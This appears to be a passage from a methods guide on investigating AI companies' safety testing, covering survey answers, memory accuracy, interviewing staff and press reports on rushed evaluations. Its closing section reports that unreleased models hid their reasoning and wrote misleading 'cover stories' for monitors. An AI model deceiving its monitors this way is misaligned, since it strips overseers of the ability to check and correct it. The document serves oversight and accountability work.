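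### What the comments add to the tick-boxes

One question in the 2026 survey is whether the company released the same version of its latest flagship model that it had used in the final round of safety evaluations. A company can answer that it did, that it changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in the documentation, or that it changed the model without explicitly describing the changes.

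Google DeepMind ticked the option for having described all the changes. But it wrote in the comment box that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version it tested and the one it released. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works.) Taken alone, this comment fits the option for undescribed changes better.

Google DeepMind explains that its full safety reports give more detail. It cites the report for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. The tick therefore seems to be based on 3.0 Pro, while the admission is about 3.1 Pro. Yet in the survey's section on outside testing, Google DeepMind labels several of its replies as answers for 3.1 Pro. Anyone who counted only the ticks would record that the company had documented every change, and would miss the gap in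 the 3.1 Pro summary.

Google DeepMind deserves credit for volunteering this. The comment shows that the released version of 3.1 Pro differed from the tested one, which is one of the seven facts listed earlier. Outsiders can't tell from it what changed or whether anyone repeated the tests. They would need a list of the changes to assess the company's judgment that these were "very minor".

The printed table repeats the same paragraph, word for word, in place of OpenAI's answer. This is almost certainly a misprint, since OpenAI does not make Gemini. The institute links to each company's original response, so an investigator can look for OpenAI's real answer there. In winter 2025 OpenAI had said that it released the version it tested, and that all internal evaluations in the system card used the final checkpoint.

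OpenAI also ticked a box for letting evaluators publish independently, without prior company approval, after the model's release, but its comments reverse the meaning of that answer. It explained that this applies when evaluators test the released model. Its usual confidentiality terms still cover results from before release, which is the period the survey is about.

In another comment, OpenAI lists CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. Its list of testers with no governance ties is longer and includes Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. The difference suggests that OpenAI pays these three, though it does not say so directly. OpenAI says elsewhere that it offers payment to all its outside assessors and that some decline.

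Comments can also show that a well-known tester did less than a reader would assume. OpenAI wrote that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. In winter 2025 Google DeepMind ticked "more than three weeks" for its testers' longest access, then explained that the testers had given interim findings before launch and continued testing afterwards. Some of their findings therefore came too late to affect the release.

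If a company ticks an answer but leaves the comment box empty, the answer may be impossible to check. In winter 2025, xAI ticked "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned outside tests, but named no tester. Z.ai named CAICT, a Chinese research institute, and gave the subject of the testing as "General Safety Issues". In 2026, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside tests. It did not explain whether it had stopped using outside testers or had read the question more strictly.

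In 2026, Meta named eight organisations in response to a question about independent testers without financial ties to the company, but did not specify how independent they were. One of them is ScaleAI, in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025. Four others, including SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, worked on biological risks. Meta describes their work as covering threat modelling and the design of experiments as well as testing, so some of them may have advised Meta without testing the model.

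### Official wording

Companies write their answers for publication, and the answers can be vague as a result. The institute lists specific safeguards for internal use, such as keeping logs for at least 30 days or restricting access to helpful-only models, and asks which ones the company requires. Anthropic answered that it has a "nuanced rigorous approach to safeguards" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use. That may be accurate, but readers can't tell from it which of the listed safeguards Anthropic requires.

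OpenAI answered the same question with "See answer to Q24, above" in all three editions. In 2025, question 24 was about the safety testing required before internal deployment. The institute then added its question about independence, which shifted the numbering and made question 24 the one about timing. OpenAI apparently carried its old answer over. The answer it meant to cite describes in some detail a system that monitors internal coding agents, but does not say how long OpenAI keeps the logs or who can use helpful-only models.

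Narrow questions got better answers. The institute asked whether the company had tested its model after training it specifically to excel at dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents. OpenAI ticked "none" for GPT-5.5, explaining that it considers tests of a helpful-only version sufficient because it does not release the model's weights. Readers therefore know that OpenAI did not run this kind of test, even if they disagree with its reasoning.

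OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body if safety testing showed that a model exceeded its own threshold for unacceptable risk. This was its position in spring 2026, before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it may have changed since.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. An answer such as OpenAI's "none" is therefore evidence of what the company is prepared to say in public. An unflattering answer is much more persuasive than a vague and reassuring one.

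### The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Hiroshima Process

The best evidence that asking companies can bring out unpublished information comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile. It scores developers on 100 indicators, each covering a piece of information that a developer might disclose. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the 2024 edition, they asked developers to submit reports on the indicators and allowed them to include facts they had never published. Each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

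The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. It is tempting to conclude that companies became much more secretive, and perhaps they did, but the researchers had also changed the indicators. To take an invented case, suppose a company satisfies 58 indicators. The researchers replace 30 of them, 25 of which the company satisfied, with 30 new ones, of which it satisfies seven. Its score falls to

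58 − 25 + 7 = 40,

although it publishes exactly as much as before. The 2025 edition also covered some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, which affects the average too. A fair comparison would use only the companies and indicators that appear in both editions.

In 2025 the researchers found companies most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Evaluations were not among the most secretive areas, which is mildly encouraging. But a disclosure index measures whether a company describes its tests, so a company can score well by openly describing a weak test.

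The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting framework, which began in February 2025. It is a voluntary questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, including risk assessment, security and incident handling. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the submissions in full. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made substantive submissions. Meta, xAI and Mistral made none, nor did the three Chinese companies, which are not based in a G7 country.

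The Hiroshima reports describe a company's general practices, so an investigator can use them to learn what the company says it normally does and then ask whether it did so for a particular model. The institute's survey includes questions about a named release, whose answers are easier to check. The three companies that submitted Hiroshima reports also answered the institute's last two surveys, so the reports add little about the companies that don't answer the survey.

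### Writing questions that force a specific answer

The wording of the questions allowed most of the vague answers above. An investigator can often get more specific answers by asking for dates, identifiers and names instead of a description.

| Question in the survey | What the answer can leave open | More specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Did outside tests come before or after broad internal deployment? | How long staff had already used the model | On what date did staff outside the development team first get access, and on what date did each outside tester deliver its findings? |
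| Did you release the version you tested? | What changed, and whether anyone repeated the tests | What are the identifiers of the tested and released versions, and which tests did you repeat after the last change? |
| What was the longest continuous access any tester had? | How long the others had, and how many people worked | For each tester, what were the first and last days of access before release, and how many people took part? |
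| Did you commission independent organisations? | Payments and ownership | For each tester, did you pay it, and do you own any part of it? |

It also matters who answers. In its instructions, the Future of Life Institute lets the recipient share the form with colleagues and skip difficult or inconvenient questions, and it does not ask anyone to sign. This makes the form easier to complete, but no particular person has to take responsibility for an answer. An investigator could ask for the name and job of whoever answered each part, and whether they relied on a record, their own work or what a colleague told them. For the few claims that matter most, it is worth requesting an attestation, a formal written statement by the company that a fact is true. The people who ran the tests need a separate questionnaire, because even a signed official answer is no substitute for what they remember.

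The institute tells companies that it will publish their answers in full and asks them not to include anything confidential. Publishing the answers lets testers and former employees read them and object. But companies will leave out details that an investigator needs, such as internal version names and the dates when staff first had access. One solution is to split the questionnaire into a public part and a confidential part, and to publish a list of the questions the company answered in confidence. OpenAI gave METR confidential information for its assessment of GPT-5, which suggests that some companies would accept this, at least from an assessor they already work with.

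Investigators should also leave time for a second round of questions. Google DeepMind's answer about versions, for example, calls for a follow-up asking which document, if any, describes the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also helps to fill in the form from the public record before sending it and ask the company to correct it. In its 2026 survey answer, Anthropic named AISI as a tester of hacking abilities, but its system card also describes AISI's tests for misaligned behaviour. If the form had already listed both, Anthropic could have confirmed or corrected them.

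Finally, every question should have separate boxes for "we don't know", "we decline to answer" and "this does not apply". Anthropic did not answer when asked whether its outside tests came before broad internal use, and as the survey stands, that could mean any of the three.

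## How accurately people remember past testing

The people who did the testing may be able to fill gaps in the company's answers. But an investigator usually reaches them months later, when they may have worked on two or three newer models. Some will lie, and even those who try to be truthful can get a lot wrong.

No published study appears to have checked what staff at AI developers remember about testing against records. The best evidence is about other groups, such as patients, voters, office workers and chief executives. It shows which kinds of fact people tend to remember and how honest mistakes arise, but it can't give an error rate for AI testers.

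### How an honest report goes wrong

People can't remember testing they never knew about. An engineer at an AI developer might set up access to a new model for a code-named account without knowing that the account belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute. If later asked whether a government institute tested the model, the engineer may honestly say no.

People also pay little attention to things that take a few seconds. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984), a review of research on how well people report past events, describes a survey of people who had signed a petition in Idaho in December 1977. Just over a year later, only 56% of the known signers reported having signed it. Some of the others had probably forgotten, and some may never have taken in what they were signing. A manager who approves dozens of requests a week could easily forget approving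 a test.

People have trouble remembering similar events separately. A red-teamer who attacks a new checkpoint every week will remember what a session is like, but perhaps not what happened in the session on 12 June. *Recall Strategies and Memory for Health Care Visits* cites a study by Means and Loftus of members of an American health plan. Members who had made more than four visits for the same condition in the period in question seemed unable to recall them individually. Professional testers soon complete more than four sessions, and may then attribute a real result to the wrong version of the model.

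People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which psychologists call telescoping. Less often, they remember events as older than they were. In research on crime surveys that Bernard and colleagues cite, victims placed 73% of incidents from the previous three months in the correct month, compared with 60% of incidents up to six months old and 49% of those up to 11 months old.

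Even the correct month may not be precise enough. METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 and the model's release fell in the same month, so a witness who remembers only the month can't say which came first. If the release date is known from records, telescoping, the tendency to remember events as more recent than they were, may make a test that finished shortly before release seem to have finished afterwards, which is unfair to the company.

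Telescoping can also hide forgetting. Sudman and Bradburn, who compared people's memories of department-store purchases with credit-card records, modelled reports of past events as the combined effect of omissions and telescoping. Suppose a tester took part in ten sessions between January and June, but forgets three of them and mistakenly includes three from the previous December. Her total is still ten, so an investigator who checked only the total would miss both errors.

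People fill gaps in memory with what usually happens. A tester who can't recall which version the team used for a biology test may say it was the helpful-only one, because that is the one teams usually use. In an experiment that Bernard and colleagues describe, researchers asked people leaving restaurants what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing. None of the restaurants had waiters, yet people agreed more about the waiters' clothes than about the waitresses'. They also described the music in more detail when the restaurant had no music than when it did.

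The researchers think people accepted what the question assumed and described a typical restaurant. A tester whose team had red-teamed only an earlier version might respond the same way to "How long did you spend red-teaming the final version?" A detailed answer, or several that agree, may therefore reflect how such work normally goes. Bernard and colleagues consider the experiment only suggestive because its design was simple.

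A related experiment found a possible way to tell what people remember from what they assume. Kronenfeld and Armstrong asked people who had recently attended a talk what colour the chalkboard was. It was blue, unlike all the others on campus, but most people said it was green. When the experimenter kept suggesting that they were mistaken, most of those who had said green backed down, while those who had said blue did not. The experiment was unpublished, and nobody in it had anything to lose. A tester whose reputation depends on an answer may stick to it for reasons other than memory.

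Researchers disagree about how predictable such mistakes are. Bernard, Killworth and Sailer, in *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V*, found it impossible to predict which contacts someone would forget or wrongly report. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, used principles from the psychology of memory to predict which types of error different informants would make, and the data strongly supported their predictions. If they are right, an investigator should trust answers that describe the normal procedure less than answers that depart from it.

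Finally, knowing how things turned out can change what people remember, which psychologists call hindsight bias. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so a tester who had slight doubts about it in August may now remember serious ones. If the release had gone ahead without trouble, the same tester might not remember having any doubts. Hindsight bias particularly affects accounts of why a company made a decision, because the witness now knows which warnings turned out to matter.

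### How often people are wrong

Bernard and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies that compared what people reported with records, observations or earlier statements. These are some of the clearest comparisons:

| What people reported | What researchers compared it with | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Sick leave over four and a half months (433 British government employees) | Leave records | Of the 205 who took none, 192 said so; of the 228 who took some, 74 answered correctly |
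| One-day stays in hospital | Objective records | Interviews missed 26% |
| Telephone calls over two weeks, written in a diary (354 customers of the British Post Office) | Monitoring at the telephone exchange | 71% were in the right band, such as 1–5 or 6–10 calls |
| Whom they communicated with most (25 deaf users of teletype machines) | Their own message logs over three weeks | The person they contacted most was among the top four they had named only 52% of the time |

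The sick-leave study is the most useful for judging memories of testing, because it separates people who had nothing to report from those who had an amount to recall. About 94% of people who had taken no leave answered correctly, compared with 32% of those who had taken some. However, "none" is an easy answer, and people who had forgotten a day's leave would also have given it.

The telephone study suggests that testers' recollections of how many attempts they made or hours they spent may be unreliable. Participants made errors even though they were keeping a diary at the time and the researchers counted any answer in the right band as correct. People who made very few calls tended to report too many, and people who made a great many tended to report too few. If testers make the same kind of error, their reports will understate the differences in effort between tests.

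In a 1984 review, Bernard and colleagues conclude that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". Errors are therefore common, but the rate depends heavily on the question, so the figure is not a reliable discount to apply to everything a witness says. The studies they reviewed measured very different errors, from forgetting a hospital stay to misjudging how many calls one had made, and "in some way" covers trivial mistakes as well as serious ones. Some of the most pessimistic findings come from the reviewers' own seven experiments on communication, and other researchers later extracted useful information from the same data.

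In the communication experiments, people who habitually kept records of their contacts, such as amateur radio operators, remembered them no better than other people did. The age of the memory explained only 6% of the differences in accuracy in these experiments, but it mattered much more in the health studies. People reported every illness from the previous week, but only 48% of those from two weeks earlier that had neither restricted their activities nor needed medical attention. Asking testers early is probably still worthwhile, but even a prompt answer can be wrong.

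People sometimes report things that never happened, especially things they think they should have done. Traugott and Katosh compared people's reports of voting in the 1976 US presidential election with voting records. Of 736 people who had neither registered nor voted, 217 said they had voted, while only 27 of the 1,417 who had registered and voted said they had not. Some of the people who wrongly said they had voted may have been lying, and others may have been thinking of an earlier election.

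This kind of error matters most when few people did the thing in question. Let p be the share of people who really took part in a test, s the share of those who say so, and f the share of the others who wrongly say they took part. Then

share of "yes" answers that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

In the voting study, about 98% of people who had voted said they had, and so did about 29% of those who hadn't. Suppose testers made errors at the same rates, and 90 of 100 staff had taken part in a test. About 97% of the "yes" answers would be true. If only ten had taken part, about 27% would be. Testers may well be far more accurate than voters, and people are less likely to confuse a specific test with another occasion. But if a few people out of a large group say they took part in an unusual test, each claim is worth checking.

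Two honest witnesses can also give very different accounts. In one study, both partners in a marriage recorded the daily experiences of one of them, and their records agreed only 31% of the time. Agreement rose to 67% when the researchers removed events that only one partner had written down, so much of the disagreement came from omissions. If one tester mentions a meeting with the release team and another doesn't, the second may have omitted it even though it happened.

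### The dispute over chief executives

The studies above are mostly about everyday life, but Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, tested chief executives, whose job was to know what their organisation was doing. They described their firms' current strategies, and two years later they described what those strategies had been at the time of the first account. Golden had validated the earlier accounts, and 58% of the later ones disagreed with them. He found that the errors seemed systematic, and suggested that the executives had either forgotten or were trying to present the past in a good light.

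Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined Golden's study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use people's accounts of the past if they collect them with a reliable and valid measure. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had left out important aspects of his research and compared it inappropriately with other studies.

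When a question is ambiguous, people may answer it differently the second time even if they remember the facts correctly. Suppose executives choose their strategy from a list, and many firms fit two of the descriptions about equally well. If executives asked twice in the same week would give the same answer only 70% of the time, then 30% of answers would disagree even if nobody forgot anything. Golden validated the earlier reports, so they are less likely to be wrong, but an executive could still have read the list differently two years later.

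The 58% therefore probably reflects more than forgetting. It should still worry anyone who wants to know why a company released a model, because reasons, like strategies, are partly open to interpretation. It is less relevant to whether the UK's AI Security Institute tested a particular model. Asking testers "Was the testing thorough?" has the same weakness as giving people an ambiguous list of strategies. If someone answers differently the second time, their memory may have changed, or they may mean something different by "thorough".

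People may also be more accurate if they don't have to answer. In Ferber and Birnbaum's study of earnings, as summarised by Bernard and colleagues, people's reports of their current wages differed from published figures by 5.1% on average, and their reports of past wages by only 6.0%. But they left out 29% of their past salaries, compared with 3% of current ones. Ferber and Birnbaum think people mostly reported the salaries they remembered and didn't guess at the others. People inquiring into testing may therefore learn more from ten remembered figures and four blanks than from 14 figures that include four guesses.

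### Judging one's own work

People can remember that something happened and still misjudge how well it went. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. The developers believed that AI had sped them up, but METR's measurements showed that it had slowed them down.

The slowdown is out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers didn't want to give up AI even for some of their tasks, which made the results hard to interpret. In 2026, METR estimated a clear speed-up for research inside Anthropic. But the developers' error is still relevant. They misjudged the direction of the effect on work they had only just done, so the passage of time can't have been the main cause of the error.

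This is another reason to be cautious about participants' opinions of how much the model helped them in Anthropic's biology exercise. Similar doubts apply to a red-teamer's opinion that the team had enough time, or that more hours would have found nothing new.

The developers in METR's trial misjudged how much time AI saved them, but they could still have known which tasks they had done and whether they had used AI on them. The trial didn't measure whether people forget that a test took place, so it isn't grounds for dismissing a tester's statement that METR had access to a model.

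### Which of the seven facts testers are likely to remember

Testers are probably most reliable on whether a test took place, if it was unusual and they took part in it. *Can Retrospective Reports Provide Accurate Job History Information?* compared older Americans' recollections of when they had been working with what they had reported at the time. The two matched in about 83% of cases, though this somewhat overstates how well people remembered, since "working" and "not working" were the only two answers and guesses would often match. People were more accurate about recent jobs, long jobs and full-time jobs, and less accurate if they had held many jobs. By the same logic, someone who spent three months building a test of hacking ability should remember that work better than someone who spent an afternoon helping with each of six tests.

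People who worked on a test are likely to know their own part in it better than anyone else's. In a study of children looking after other children, the children agreed with trained observers about 80% of the time on whether they were caring for someone else, but a little less than half the time on who was caring for them. Children are an imperfect comparison for engineers, but a contractor is still likely to describe the prompts she wrote more accurately than what the whole project covered.

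The version tested is harder to remember, because the tester may have seen it only as a name on a screen and can easily assume it was the version the team normally used. Testers are also likely to forget exact results, although they may well remember that the model did something alarming.

People remember dates and effort poorly, except for dates that many people know. In rural Mexico, community leaders gave accurate and consistent answers to questions such as when their community got electricity. They disagreed widely about what percentage of people usually ate eggs, a figure nobody had announced. A tester may likewise remember the week of a public launch but not the day she received the model. Estimates of hours or attempts have the same problem as the telephone diaries, and judgments of whether the effort was sufficient have the problem METR found.

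People are likely to remember how testing affected the release decision less accurately than other facts about the testing, because past thoughts and intentions are hard to recall. *On the "Remembrance of Things Past"* compared what 18-year-olds said about their past with measurements that researchers had taken since their birth. Agreement was lower for psychological states and family processes than for the other subjects, which included changes of residence and injuries.

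Schwarz (2007) points out that people's own reports are the only way to learn about their inner states, even though those reports are often unclear when they cover long periods. Records can show that an executive received the test results on Tuesday and approved the release on Thursday, but not what she thought of the results. The best substitute for her memory is what she wrote or told someone in those two days, before she knew how the release would go.

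## Interviewing current and former staff

Often only the people involved in a test can say who objected, what the team planned but left out, or what colleagues said in the release meeting. Interviews are slow, and staff who talk may lose their jobs, so it makes sense to save interviews for questions that outside records and the company's own answers leave open.

### Who would know

Before looking for names, it helps to list the jobs that would let someone learn each of the seven facts about a test.

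| Fact | Who would know at first hand | Who may only have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone ran the test | The testers; the engineers who gave them access | Press officers; other research teams |
| When they ran it | The testers; whoever scheduled the launch | Executives |
| Which version they tested | The engineers who set up the model for the test | Contractors who saw only a code name |
| Scope | Whoever wrote the test plan | Red-teamers who worked on one part of it |
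| Effort | The testers; managers who approve computing time and invoices | Product managers |
| Result | Whoever scored the outputs and wrote the report | Staff who read a summary |
| Effect on the release decision | The executives and reviewers who made the decision | Testers who learned of it by email |

Companies sometimes describe their procedures in enough detail to make this list more specific. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may look at these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For a recent OpenAI model, an investigator can therefore look for whoever prepared the review before internal deployment, and separately for whoever prepared the one before external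 deployment.

### Choosing whom to interview

People who have left a company are easier to reach than people who still work there, and they may feel freer to talk. But some left because they were unhappy with how the company handled safety. Suppose half of a company's former testers think the testing of a model was rushed, and a fifth of its current testers do. If w is the share of former staff among the people interviewed, then

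share who say "rushed" = 0.5w + 0.2(1 − w).

If 20% of the people who worked on the tests have left, the true share is 26%, but an investigator whose interviewees are 80% former staff will get about 44%. Weighting current and former staff by their real numbers corrects for this only if the current staff who agreed to talk have the same opinions as those who refused.

Interviewees found through a well-known critic of the company probably share some of the critic's opinions. They may also have discussed the events with each other, so five matching accounts could all come from one person. Interviewees chosen by the company's press office are likely to favor the company.

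How an investigator finds interviewees matters most when reporting how many people held a view, and much less when a claim can be checked. If a bitter former employee says that the team received the final version on a Tuesday, and the access logs show the same day, it makes no difference how the investigator found her.

Former staff know little about what happened after they left, so an investigator should note each person's last day at work next to what they said.

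Field, Douglas and Krueger's study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is a useful model for recruitment. They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which makes recommendations less likely to stay among friends.

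One study invited 182 people and interviewed 25, or about 14%. Seven of the 25 worked at a leading AI company and four had previously. At that response rate, an investigator who needs to interview four people who tested a particular model may have to contact everyone who tested it. Counting refusals by team is useful because silence from the whole release team leaves a different gap in the evidence than scattered refusals do.

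The study also shows how much the results can depend on who is interviewed. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. If Field and colleagues had interviewed only one of these groups, they would have reported much more agreement than there was.

### Agreeing the terms

Before the interview, the investigator and the interviewee should agree on what the investigator may publish and how to describe the interviewee. People disagree about what journalists' phrases such as "on background" and "off the record" mean, so it is safer to write the terms out. The terms should cover whether the investigator may quote the interviewee, who else will learn the interviewee's name, how long the investigator will keep the recording, and the deadline for withdrawing.

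Field and colleagues read each participant a script. Participants could skip any question and had 48 hours to withdraw or change answers before the researchers anonymised the transcript. The researchers then deleted the recording, unless the participant had asked otherwise, and promised to delete the transcripts at the end of the research. This protects participants well, but an investigator who expects the company to dispute the findings may need to keep the notes longer, and should say so at the start.

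Assessors working inside a company may have to accept stricter terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which began a four-month assessment at OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can trust what Apollo publishes from these discussions more than ordinary interview material, but Apollo could have to leave out a true account of an unminuted meeting because OpenAI preferred not to confirm it.

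A source's reason for staying anonymous is also worth publishing. Some of the people in NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC report from May 2025, asked not to be named because they weren't authorised to speak publicly. Others who talk to reporters say they fear retaliation. Readers learn more about the company from the second reason, though an investigator can rarely confirm it.

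### The interview

The interviewer should start by asking for an open-ended account, for example: "Tell me everything you remember about testing this model, from when you first got it until the release." The interviewer should try not to interrupt, even if the story wanders. Specific questions should come later because they can suggest an answer, as the earlier experiment with the imaginary waiters showed.

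Next, the interviewer tries to establish the order of events. People who can't remember the date of an event may still know that it came before the launch meeting, after a colleague's wedding or during an outage. The interviewee should suggest these landmarks first. The interviewer can then add events with known dates, such as the safety review or the day the company announced the model. Asking "Was that before or after the launch meeting?" is better than saying "That was in early June, wasn't it?"

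The interviewer then goes back through the important statements and asks how the person knows each one. The person may have done it, seen it, read it, heard it from someone or worked it out. The interviewer notes the answer beside the statement and, if the person heard it from someone else, tries to find that source. At companies that keep teams apart, even senior staff may know about other teams' tests only secondhand.

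Many of these methods come from the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s to help police question witnesses. In its original form it has four parts:

1. The witness mentally returns to the scene, including the place, the people and their own mood.
2. The witness reports everything, even details that seem trivial or incomplete.
3. The witness goes through the events in a different order, often backwards.
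4. The witness describes the events from another person's position.

Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on building trust, letting the witness do most of the talking, and basing questions on what the witness has just described.

The first three parts suit an interview about testing. A tester could picture her desk and the dashboard on her screen, then recount events backwards from release day. The fourth is riskier because a tester asked to imagine what the head of safety saw may start guessing.

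The evidence for the cognitive interview is good. A 1999 meta-analysis by Köhnken and colleagues combined 55 comparisons with other interviews, involving nearly 2,500 people. Cognitive interviews produced many more correct details and slightly more wrong ones. About 85% of the details were correct, compared with 82% in ordinary interviews. The main benefit is that people remember more, and the interviewer still has to find out which details are wrong.

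Most of this research used cooperative volunteers who had watched a film or a staged event, often not long before. A tester trying to distinguish one session from 30 similar ones half a year later has a harder task. The method also wasn't designed to detect lying.

### From "rushed" to checkable claims

Suppose a red-teamer says, "Testing was rushed." When the interviewer asks what made her think so, she says her team had planned two weeks of jailbreak tests and got four days. The interviewer then asks how she knows about the two weeks, and she says she wrote the plan.

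She can't remember when the four days began. Asked about events around that time, she recalls getting the model the morning after her manager announced the launch date at a meeting, and sending her report on the Friday before the launch. The interviewer then asks what the team left out. "The long conversations," she says. "We only tried single prompts." The interviewer asks whether the people who approved the release knew this. She says they did, because her manager told her they had read the report.

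"Rushed" has now become four claims:

- The written plan allowed two weeks for jailbreak tests. She wrote it, and the document should still exist.
- Her team received the model the morning after the launch-date meeting and reported on the Friday before launch. She was there for both, and the calendar and the email would have dates.
- Her team tried no jailbreaks spread over several turns before the release. She knows this about her own team, but another team may have tried some.
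- The people who approved the release had read her report. She only heard this, so the interviewer needs to ask the manager or one of the approvers.

If the manager confirms all four claims but thinks that four days was enough, the investigator can report both opinions.

### Protecting the source

Contact should go through personal phones and accounts, since a company can search the ones it provides. The published text can also give a source away. Suppose an article says that "an employee" of a company with 2,000 staff revealed a test score. If only four employees knew the score, the company can narrow the source down to those four. If the article also says that the source has since left, and only one of the four has left, the company knows who it was.

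Harmless details can have the same effect in combination. If 40 of the 2,000 employees work on testing, and one employee in ten joined this year, then "a tester who joined this year" describes about

2,000 × (40/2,000) × (1/10) = 4 people,

assuming the testing team hired at the same rate as everyone else.

An article can protect a source by making the details vague enough to fit more people. It could say that the result was above the limit the team had set, which perhaps 30 people learned from a summary, instead of giving the exact score. It could also call the source "a person who knew the result" instead of "a former employee". If the company has no other reason to suspect anyone, it then has a 1 in 30 chance of guessing the source. The source usually knows best how many people know a detail, so the interviewer should ask "Who else knows this?" about each sensitive one.

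Blurring should make a description less precise without making it false, so the investigator shouldn't change someone's job or sex. It also prevents readers from comparing the exact score with anything. The investigator can keep the exact score in the confidential notes in case a record turns up.

Researchers can easily make a participant's description vague in one place and forget to do so in another. The main table of participants in Field and colleagues lists academics only by position, but the appendix gives one student's university and one professor's country, though both may have agreed to this. Readers can also use participant numbers to collect everything one person said, so it is safer to leave the number off a sensitive quotation.

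### Writing up and returning for corrections

Soon after the interview, the investigator should list the interviewee's claims and the basis for each, then send them the list to correct. Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations before publication. Sending the whole draft is unwise, because one interviewee could learn what another said or adjust their account to match.

If someone changes a claim, the investigator should keep both versions, since the corrected one is not necessarily better, and ask why it changed. Having checked a calendar is a good reason. If the person just wants the claim to sound less bad, the investigator should look again at the terms they agreed on.

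The company should then have a chance to respond to the specific claims, worded so that they don't reveal who made them. This is fair to the company, and its answer may contain facts that the sources didn't know.

### What reporters learned about GPT-4o

In 2024, The Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. According to the article, which the Sun Journal republished, three anonymous people said that some safety team members felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. They also said that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The testers fitted their evaluations into one week.

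An anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they were done in a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said the week was enough. He also described an agreement made in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Under it, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. The team held rehearsals and had evaluators ready in several cities. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

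The one-week figure is therefore strong evidence, since the critics and the company agree on it. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and readers can't settle that without knowing which tests the testers ran. The party invitation and the April agreement should both have left dated messages, but readers have to take the reporters' word for the invitation and the representative's word for the agreement.

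The article also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He resigned in February, three months before the launch, so his remark is first-hand evidence about earlier work at OpenAI, but not about the week it tested GPT-4o.

### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes the same eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers. The second description is more useful because someone can be "familiar with the matter" without having tested anything.

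The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the main claims, which are that GPT-4 had six months of testing while testers had only days for o3, and that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see how dangerous they could become. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

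Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

Outside records only partly support the claim about o3. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which is longer than "days" suggests, though other testers may well have had less. The six months for GPT-4 is also a doubtful comparison. Field and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that it spent this time on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, which covers much more than testing. Testing periods probably shrank, but by less than a drop from six months to a few days.

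The fine-tuning claim is easier to check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini includes a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o on a biological task, but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. OpenAI may have run other such tests without publishing them, but it later told the Future of Life Institute that it had run none on GPT-5.5, which makes the insiders' account more believable.

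The dispute over checkpoints is about what "nearly identical" means. An investigator could ask the former employee which checkpoint the team tested, what changed afterwards and whether anyone repeated the tests.

### Unreleased models in 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills cites more than two dozen sources inside and outside the companies, but doesn't say how many belong to each group. According to the sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, or whether to train them at all.

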